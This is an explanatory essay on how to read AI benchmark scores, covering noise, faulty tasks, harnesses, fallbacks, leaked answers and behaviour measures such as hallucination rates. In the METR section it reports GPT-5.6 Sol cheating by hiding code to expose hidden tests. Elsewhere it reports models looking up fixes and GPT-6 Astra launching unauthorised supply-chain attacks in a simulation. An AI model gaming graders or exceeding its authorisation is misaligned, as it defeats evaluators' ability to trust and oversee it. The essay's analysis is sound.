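$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}$$

where $L$ is the number of candidates, $G$ is the number of runs and $\sigma$ is the noise in a single run. The approximation is too high for short lists. For 20 candidates it gives 2.45 standard errors instead of the exact 1.87. But it does show that more runs reduce the bias slowly, since halving it takes four times as many, and that a longer list of candidates raises it slowly.

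After correcting for luck, picking the best model for each question still removed an average of 54% of the best single model's errors across the benchmarks. Nobody can pick this way in practice without already knowing the answers, and most of the team works at Martian, which sells software for routing questions between models. Still, the result is good evidence that models differ in which questions they can answer, and not only in their luck.

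*Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate societies, recommends that anyone comparing best results state how many configurations they tried and how many times they ran each one. Benchmark tables seldom include the number of configurations tried.

Some differences between settings are real. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its "max" setting and ties with its rivals at "xhigh". More reasoning usually helps, so most of that lead is probably real, though expensive. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.4-point drop on GDP.pdf between "high" and "xhigh" is harder to judge. With 500 attempts at each setting, noise between runs accounts for a difference of at most about 2.9 points in a typical comparison, so the drop looks like more than chance. But it attracted attention because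 it was odd, and a few odd pairs are bound to turn up by chance among dozens of models and nine benchmarks.

### The difference between two scores

Calling a model strong at one thing and weak at another is a claim about a difference, and differences are less reliable than the scores they come from. If two tests have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, a correlation of $r_{xy}$ and equally spread-out scores, the reliability of the difference between them is

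$$r_D=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{xx}+r_{yy})-r_{xy}}{1-r_{xy}}$$

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If each test has a variance of 1, then 0.1 of that is error. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what they have in common and leaves a variance of 0.4. The errors don't cancel, so their variances add up to 0.2, half of the variance that is left.

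Suppose two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate at 0.68, Epoch AI's typical figure for benchmarks from different categories. The difference between their scores then has a reliability of 0.69. If each test's reliability were 0.8, the reliability of the difference would drop to 0.38.

Each score is less reliable among frontier models because their general ability varies less. If their general ability is half as spread out, as in the earlier estimate of how uneven a leader should be, reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.8. But the reliability of the difference between two scores stays at 0.69, because subtracting one from the other removes general ability. So a profile of the top ten models is no noisier in its shape than a profile of all models, though its level is harder to determine.

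Psychologists learned this from tests on people. They used to draw many conclusions from a child's highest and lowest scores on the Wechsler intelligence scales, which have about a dozen subtests. McDermott, Fantuzzo and Glutting (1990) argued in *Just Say No to Subtest Analysis* that the evidence didn't support the practice. Binder, Iverson and Brooks (2009) wrote in *To Err Is Human* that healthy adults who take many tests for brain damage commonly get some abnormally low scores. If "abnormal" means the bottom 5%, a healthy person taking twenty unrelated tests has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal score. Real tests are correlated, which lowers that figure, but a single low score is still weak evidence of brain damage.

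Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting a score on part of a test only if it predicts a person's true ability in that part better than the total score does. A short section of a long test often fails this criterion because the total score is based on many more questions.

Arena's category ratings have wider margins of error than its overall ratings because they are based on fewer votes. The top model's overall rating has a margin of ±10, but its rating for conversations with several turns, based on only 605 votes, has a margin of ±25.

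### GPT-6.2 Astra and software engineering

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 long professional tasks in 11 domains, from chip design to law. At the end of the month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. They also call Astra bad at software engineering in their headline.

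Astra leads Fable by 2.9 points overall, or about six tasks. If we treat every task as pass or fail and the two scores as separate measurements, the difference has a standard error of 3.8 points. Partial credit in some domains and a task-by-task comparison would both reduce that error. Astra's lead of 8.4 points over Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place, is more than twice its standard error, while Fable's lead of 5.5 points over Carbon is about 1.6 times its standard error. Kan and colleagues write that Astra and Fable are "decisively" above all other models, but the totals support this better for Astra than for Fable.

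The software engineering result is much weaker evidence of a real gap. Each domain has about 19 tasks on average, so one task is worth more than 5 points, and at Astra's overall score the standard error for a single domain is 9 points. If Astra were equally good at all 11 domains, with a 19.3% chance of solving any task, it would still solve one task or none in a given domain about 9% of the time. There would be a 66% chance of that happening in at least one domain, so Astra would probably appear to have a weak spot even if it had none.

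Comparing Fable with another model doesn't help much when there are only 19 tasks. For its lead over Astra to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, Fable would have to solve at least six tasks that Astra failed, a gap of 32 points, even if Astra solved none that Fable failed.

The article is for paying subscribers, and the public headline doesn't include Astra's software score, the number of software tasks or other models' scores on them. Without these, readers can't tell whether "bad" means worse than Astra's results elsewhere, its rivals or its predecessor. SemiAnalysis may also have reasons beyond the score, such as what its engineers saw in the transcripts.

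By Haberman's test, the overall GDPx score might well be the better guide to Astra's software ability. Say that frontier models' true ability in a domain varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. With an error of 9, the reliability of a domain score is about 0.44. If true software ability has a correlation of 0.8 with the overall score, the overall score accounts for 64% of the variation in it, which is more. A domain would need about 43 tasks to catch up. (Both figures are guesses. If software ability had little to do with the rest, the domain score would win even with 19 tasks.)

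A score of zero is also easy to overinterpret. When GDPx came out, every model scored zero in law, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on the Turkish software site Tamindir. A model that could solve 15% of such tasks would still fail 19 in a row about 5% of the time.

Other coding results give a better idea of whether Astra has a problem. On Arena's front-end leaderboard, Astra was fifth with 1766 ±15, 58 points behind Fable 5.2. The margin of error on that difference is 22, so the gap is real, and voters should prefer Fable's web pages to Astra's about 58 times in 100. But Astra is level with the models in third and fourth place, and 2 points above its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the cheaper Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, which would make sense if Astra's extra ability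 lay mostly outside coding. These results suggest that Astra is good at software but not the best, at least for web pages, and that its largest gains were outside coding.

Unlike a child taking a psychologist's test, a model doesn't tire after an hour or two or remember the questions next time, so a tester who doubts a result can give it more tasks. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between two models that score near 50%, a tester needs about 390 tasks per model if each takes a different set. About 150 are enough if both models take the same tasks and their results differ on a fifth of them.

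The main obstacle is cost. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task on GDPx, according to Tamindir, so running it on 150 software tasks at that rate would cost about $7,700. Someone would also have to write the tasks, and SemiAnalysis needed 14 outside suppliers to produce its 206.

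## Checking whether a score measures the ability it names

Running more tasks makes a score more precise, but it doesn't fix a faulty test. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how benchmark makers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers, and only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. They advise makers to define the ability first, prepare for leaked questions and study the errors models make, among other steps. Readers can't assume that a benchmark's makers did this, so they have to check some of it themselves.

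The first check is whether each task gives credit for a correct answer, because little else matters if it doesn't. High scores need the same checks as low ones, because a developer that looks for faults only in the tasks its model failed will miss the faults that raised its score.

### The tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. The original programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so they may reject a different fix that works just as well.

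OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific details that the description left open. In 18.8%, they checked for things the description never mentioned. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a working fix that names the function anything else fails. Another task's description covers only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

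The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9% after rising only six points in six months, and that slowdown prompted the audit. When leading models all stall at about the same score, well short of full marks, faulty tasks are a likely reason. Another sign of a faulty task is that several strong models give the same "wrong" answer.

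Strong models lose the most points when tests reject correct answers. Suppose the tests reject 16.4% of correct fixes at random. A model that really solves 95% of the tasks then scores 79.4, and one that really solves 50% scores 41.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to about 38.

Faulty tasks can also change how models rank if they don't affect every model equally. Suppose two models each solve 95% of the sound tasks, but one also remembers from its training what the original programmers called their functions. If those names let it pass half of the faulty tasks, it scores 87.6%, while the other model passes none of them and still scores 79.4%. The other model looks about 8 points worse at programming, although the two differ only in what they know about the test.

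OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). A LessWrong post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower, but OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

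The best score on SWE-bench Pro was suspiciously high. Frontier models had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. In about 30 and 69 of the broken tasks, respectively, the main fault was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least about 26 or 36 others. It could have done so by guessing what the hidden tests required or by already knowing it.

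A benchmark can contain errors even when experts wrote its questions and the questions are unpublished. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

Those errors undermined an earlier conclusion about what models couldn't do. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which is enough to account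 for every problem that had seemed out of reach.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is the source of the scores below.

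| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. When the conversation gets long, it replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction). With these features on, Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, higher than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness.

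OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, even though it had finished the game Pokémon FireRed and solved an open problem in mathematics. A score this far below a model's results on similar tasks is a good reason to check the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

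Either score can be defended as the one that describes Astra. ARC Prize argues that giving everyone the same minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability, and Astra's score is 62.7%. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products run them that way. The standard harness would then be measuring a handicapped version of Astra that no ChatGPT user would use, and 99.9% would describe the model better.

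The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games. Astra solved nearly everything once it could remember its own reasoning, so the missing 36 points in the standard harness have more to do with memory than with the games. But the higher score can't be used to rank Astra against a model that ran without similar help. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. It also mentions that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Companies' models may therefore differ less in their ability at these games than in their standard scores.

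Astra outscores Sol in both setups, by 62.7% to 7.8% in the standard harness and by roughly 99% to 38% with OpenAI's settings. In the second comparison, though, Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a less public set.

Scores on more common tests also depend on how the test is run. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. One model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings in standard testing software.

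The company that hosts the model can affect the score even more. GLM-4.6, an open model, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or passed on the wrong settings. Hosts tended to serve new models worse than established ones, so a surprisingly bad score in the first week after a release is worth rerunning through another host.

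### Refusals, fallbacks and limits

A model can also lose marks because safeguards stop it from answering. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a request was blocked, testers could count the task as a failure or send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers wanted a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone, while others wanted a "practical" score that reflected what a customer would get.

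A score "with fallback" is the score of a system with at least two models in it:

$$S=(1-f)\,p+f\,q$$

Here $f$ is the share of questions that go to the second model, $p$ is the first model's score on the questions it answers, and $q$ is the second model's score on the rest.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% with fallback on Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of very hard questions. That was more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8, which therefore scored about 46%. Suppose that a fifth of the questions (an invented figure) were blocked and went to Opus 4.8, and that they were no harder than the others. Fable 5 then got 55.1% of its own questions right. If the tester had counted every blocked question as a failure, the same answers from Fable 5 would have given it a score of only 44.1%, about two points behind Opus 4.8.

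Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly science questions, although Anthropic expected it in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models served about 4% of output tokens (pieces of text). The 8% figure is a share of tasks and the 4% figure is a share of tokens, so they don't show that fallback became half as common. A fallback model that writes short answers could handle 8% of the tasks and produce only 4% of the tokens.

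Low scores in biology, chemistry and security, alongside good ones in physics and mathematics, suggest that safeguards are the cause. Some of the blocked questions will be harmless, since Anthropic accepts that its safeguards for Fable 5.1 will still block some benign requests. A laboratory that wants help with biology should count the blocks against the model, because its staff will run into them too. But someone judging risk should not treat them as a sign of low ability. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 has the same base model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, so it may well have the knowledge even when safeguards block its answers.

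Models may also get different versions of the same question. On HLE-Diamond, a model that can't take images gets only the words of the image questions. On GDP.pdf, even two models that can both take images may get different inputs, because some services limit the number of images per request. To stay within the limit, Artificial Analysis combines up to four pages into one image and, if that isn't enough, sends the remaining pages as text only. One model may therefore get a chart at a smaller size than another model does, or not get it at all.

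Token and time limits can make a model fail problems it could have solved with more of either. FrontierMath allows a model one million tokens per problem, and a model that reaches the limit without submitting an answer scores zero on that problem. On FrontierCode 2.0, Artificial Analysis stops each attempt after a fixed time and grades the code as the model left it, so a model on a slow service is less likely to finish. Artificial Analysis also sets a 16,384-token output limit for models that don't reason before answering, while reasoning models can use the maximum their developers allow.

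Readers can check how many attempts ended at a limit or without an answer. If a model failed 20 tasks and ran out of time on 15 of them, the score mostly measures its speed. That may be useful to a buyer with a deadline, but it is weak evidence that the model can't do the work.

### The scoring rule

METR gives three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. They are 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three come from the same attempts and differ only in how METR counted cheating.

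For these tasks, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its early submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
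| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | Over 270 hours | |

The choice has such a large effect because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Suppose a model solves one of those five honestly, cheats on three and fails the other. Its success rate on long tasks is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester excludes the three tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only two tasks.

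Each way of scoring tasks on which the model cheated makes an assumption about what it could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed those tasks, which is too harsh if it could have solved them but took a shortcut. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets past the grader, which is a different ability from writing software. Leaving those tasks out assumes they were no harder for the model than the others, so a model that cheats mostly when it is stuck would look too good.

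METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. From other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, which suggests that the 270-hour figure is badly wrong. It had earlier put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so whether Sol ranks above or below that model depends on the treatment of cheating. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

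A scoring rule can mislead even without any cheating. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so solving every game slowly doesn't earn full marks. A score of 62.7% might look far below human level because ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the environments, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

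When models grade a benchmark, readers should check which models they are. AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, uses a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model as judges, and one of the three decides each comparison between two models' files. If judges favour models from their own company, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have an advantage. Such a bias can't explain why Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did poorly on the test, because three of the models that beat it came from xAI, Meta and Moonshot AI, which have no model on the panel.

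### Leaked tasks and training for the test

A model may score very well because it has seen the answers. During the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a setting called `edit_only`, but the task description didn't. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting and inferred that the hidden tests would check for it.

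If a model solves a task that nobody could solve from the description alone, that is strong evidence of a leak. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of that rise could therefore reflect better memory of the test, although OpenAI doesn't say how many of those tasks earlier models had solved.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce fixes or the wording of tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised each model's score. Since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all seen tasks, the leak may have raised scores in general more than it changed the ranking.

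Models can also look up answers during the test. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports a study of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own competing models. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Hyrax takes this to mean that over half of the successes may not reflect problem-solving, but the drop in the score suggests a smaller problem. The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points, and closing the routes lowered the score by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent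 of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis now gives zero on FrontierCode 2.0 to any attempt that its scanner catches looking up the solution.

Training aimed at a test is harder to detect, because a developer can train a model on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. A large gain on one benchmark with little change elsewhere is suspicious. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, but TNW reports that both scored 61 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used at the time. OpenAI may have made real progress on unfamiliar games, or it may have trained Astra on many similar games, using the public examples as a template. The scores fit both explanations, and there is no direct evidence of the second.

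It also helps to know who had access to the questions. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A good result from an OpenAI model is therefore more convincing on problems the company hasn't seen, although its access to the others doesn't show that it trained on them.

Published scores can also change after a launch. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score for Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that settings and grading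 often change in the last hours before a release. Either way, a developer's scores are safer to use once an independent tester has reproduced them.

### A second test of the same ability

A test can pass all these checks for faults and still measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to find positive evidence that a test measures the ability it names. Two measures of the same ability should agree even if they work in different ways, and they should agree with each other more than with measures of other abilities.

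Here is an invented example with four benchmarks: short maths questions, long maths projects, short coding questions and long coding projects.

| Pair of benchmarks | Same ability | Same format | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions and maths projects | Yes | No | 0.72 |
| Coding questions and coding projects | Yes | No | 0.70 |
| Maths questions and coding projects | No | No | 0.58 |
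| Coding questions and maths projects | No | No | 0.60 |
| Maths questions and coding questions | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Maths projects and coding projects | No | Yes | 0.82 |

The two maths benchmarks agree better with each other (0.72) than either does with a coding benchmark in the other format (0.58 and 0.60). This is evidence that maths ability exists and that both benchmarks partly measure it. But the maths projects and coding projects agree even better (0.82), so a model with a low score for coding projects may simply be bad at long projects of any kind. Its scores for coding questions and maths projects would help to tell whether it is.

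Epoch AI's comparison of 17 real benchmarks is a weaker version of this test. Pairs of benchmarks from the same category agreed somewhat better than pairs from different categories. But benchmarks in the same category also tend to share a format, which may explain part of the difference.

A reader can check a single model's strength or weakness by seeing whether it turns up again on a test built differently. GPT-6 Astra leads on maths benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a different kind of maths test, made up of 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Since there were no published solutions, no model could have memorised one, though it could still draw on related work. With a budget of $300 per problem,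 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the four other systems solved none.

Astra therefore came first on a very different maths test too. Its score of 3% doesn't contradict its high scores elsewhere, because these problems are far harder and tests agree when they rank the models in the same order. But two solved problems are weak evidence. If Astra and a rival were equally likely to solve each problem, and exactly one of them solved each, Astra would solve both a quarter of the time. Astra's lead in maths isn't just part of a lead in everything, since TNW reports that on the Artificial Analysis coding index it was level with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 and three points behind Fable 5.1.

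There is less support for the claim that Gemini 4 Carbon is weak at knowledge work. The press reports based it on AA-Briefcase, but Carbon came first on AutomationBench-AA, which the same index also classes as knowledge work. On AutomationBench-AA, models make routine changes in office software and get 50 turns. On AA-Briefcase, they get up to 500 turns to produce files, and judges compare the analysis and presentation. The two results support the narrower claim that Carbon is behind several rivals at producing reports and spreadsheets for long projects.

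## Reading measures of behaviour

Leading models get some of their oddest ranks on measures of behaviour, such as how often a model guesses, flatters the user or goes beyond its instructions. General ability raises a model's scores on most tests of skill, but it may make little difference to its score on a measure of behaviour, or even lower it.

### Safety scores and general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely results on safety benchmarks follow general ability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks, reversing scales where needed so that higher always meant safer. The last column below uses those correlations as loadings to estimate how often a model 1.5 standard deviations above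 average in capability would score below average on each test.

| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability | Chance that a strong model is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 30% |
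| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the answer | −0.37 | 73% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 | 81% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 91% |

Stronger models score higher on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. They did worse on the sycophancy test, which measures how a model behaves when the user has made a preference clear. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between moral knowledge and moral behaviour might explain the pattern, but they warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability. A benchmark's name doesn't show that correlation either. BBQ also has questions whose text does settle the answer, and results on those had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

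They class any correlation below 0.4 as low, including negative ones such as the −0.67 between capability and sycophancy. For someone reading ranks, that is a strong correlation. It predicts a capable model's bad rank for sycophancy about as well as one ordinary capability benchmark predicts another (0.675 on average in the same data).

A measure's result depends on its formula as well as on the behaviour it is meant to capture. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, it is right about 70% of the time. On the same set of questions, one measure of calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that always gives 90% and is right 90% of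 the time scores 0.09, while one that always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Differences in Brier score between models therefore mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

Those were models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the exact correlations are now history. The later evidence is mostly about guessing. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that a model's place on the Artificial Analysis index didn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate. Accuracy rose strongly with model size but the hallucination rate didn't follow size, as The Decoder reported. The two measures have also had different leaders in four leaderboards over the past year:

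| Leaderboard | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| November 2026, revised questions | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, less than a year before Argon's 4%. The drop is large even allowing for the new questions, and it suggests that a developer can change this behaviour quickly if it wants to.

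A negative correlation needn't mean that stronger models have worse tendencies, because some misconduct takes skill. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra is also very capable at hacking. The older models may have attempted fewer attacks, or they may have tried and failed. Counting attempts as well as successes would help to distinguish these explanations.

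### Three figures from the same answers

AA-Omniscience sorts answers into four groups: right ($c$), wrong ($i$), partly right ($p$) and declined ($a$). An answer of "25" where the key has 24.8 is partly right. Jackson and colleagues compute three figures from these counts:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+i+p+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{i+p+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+i+p+a}$$

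The net score (the Omniscience Index in the 2025 paper) is $100\,[A-H(1-A)]$, where $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the hallucination rate, both as fractions. Any two of these three figures determine the third.

This explains how Gemini 3 Pro could lead the combined score in November 2025 despite a hallucination rate of 88%. It scored 13, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, because it got 53% of the questions right. With the same hallucination rate but Grok 4's accuracy of 39%, it would have scored about −15. If it had kept its accuracy but had Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate of 48%, it would have scored about 30.

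The test even asks models not to guess. The instructions say to answer only when confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. A model's rate could well be higher in ordinary use, where nobody gives it that advice. (Some declined answers may also come from safeguards and have nothing to do with doubt.)

A guess raises the net score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, answering lowers its score by 0.4 points on average. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original paper. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions.

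### What goes in the denominator

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. This makes it easy to misread, as three invented models show. Each answered 100 questions, and none gave a partly right answer.

| | Model F | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67 | 30 | 1 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 | 1 |
| Declined | 3 | 30 | 98 |
| Hallucination rate | 91% | 57% | 1% |
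| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Net score | 37 | −10 | 0 |

Model F's rate is 30 / (30 + 3), or 91%. Model G's is 40 / (40 + 30), or 57%. G gave ten more wrong answers than F, yet looks much more trustworthy by this measure. Model H has an almost perfect rate and is useless for looking up facts. MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that Jackson and colleagues list with a 1% rate, is probably a real example of a model like H.

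The same thing happens with real models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. It gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones, so around 58% of its answers were wrong, leaving aside partly right ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, but by the same calculation about 44% of its answers were wrong.

A model's rate can also go up because it has learned something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its rate is 50%, because it gives wrong answers to 25 of the 50 questions it doesn't get right. Its successor learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions and is otherwise the same. It still gives 25 wrong answers, but there are now only 30 questions it doesn't get right, so its rate is 83%. Someone comparing only the two rates would think the new model makes things up more often.

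The right figure depends on the use. A publisher that prints answers without checking them should look at the share of given answers that are wrong, because that's the chance that a printed answer is false. A help desk that has to deal with each mistake should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. On 1,000 questions like these, it would have to deal with 300 mistakes from Model F and 400 from Model G.

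The hallucination rate is most useful when the real questions will be much harder than the benchmark's. Suppose a firm asks about its own obscure products and each model can answer only 10% of the questions correctly. If their hallucination rates stayed the same, F would answer 82% of the questions wrongly and G 51%, so G would now be the safer choice. That is a big assumption. Jackson and colleagues caution that their grouping of models into more and less reliable may not hold for questions of a different difficulty, and the firm would do better to test the models on a sample of its own questions.

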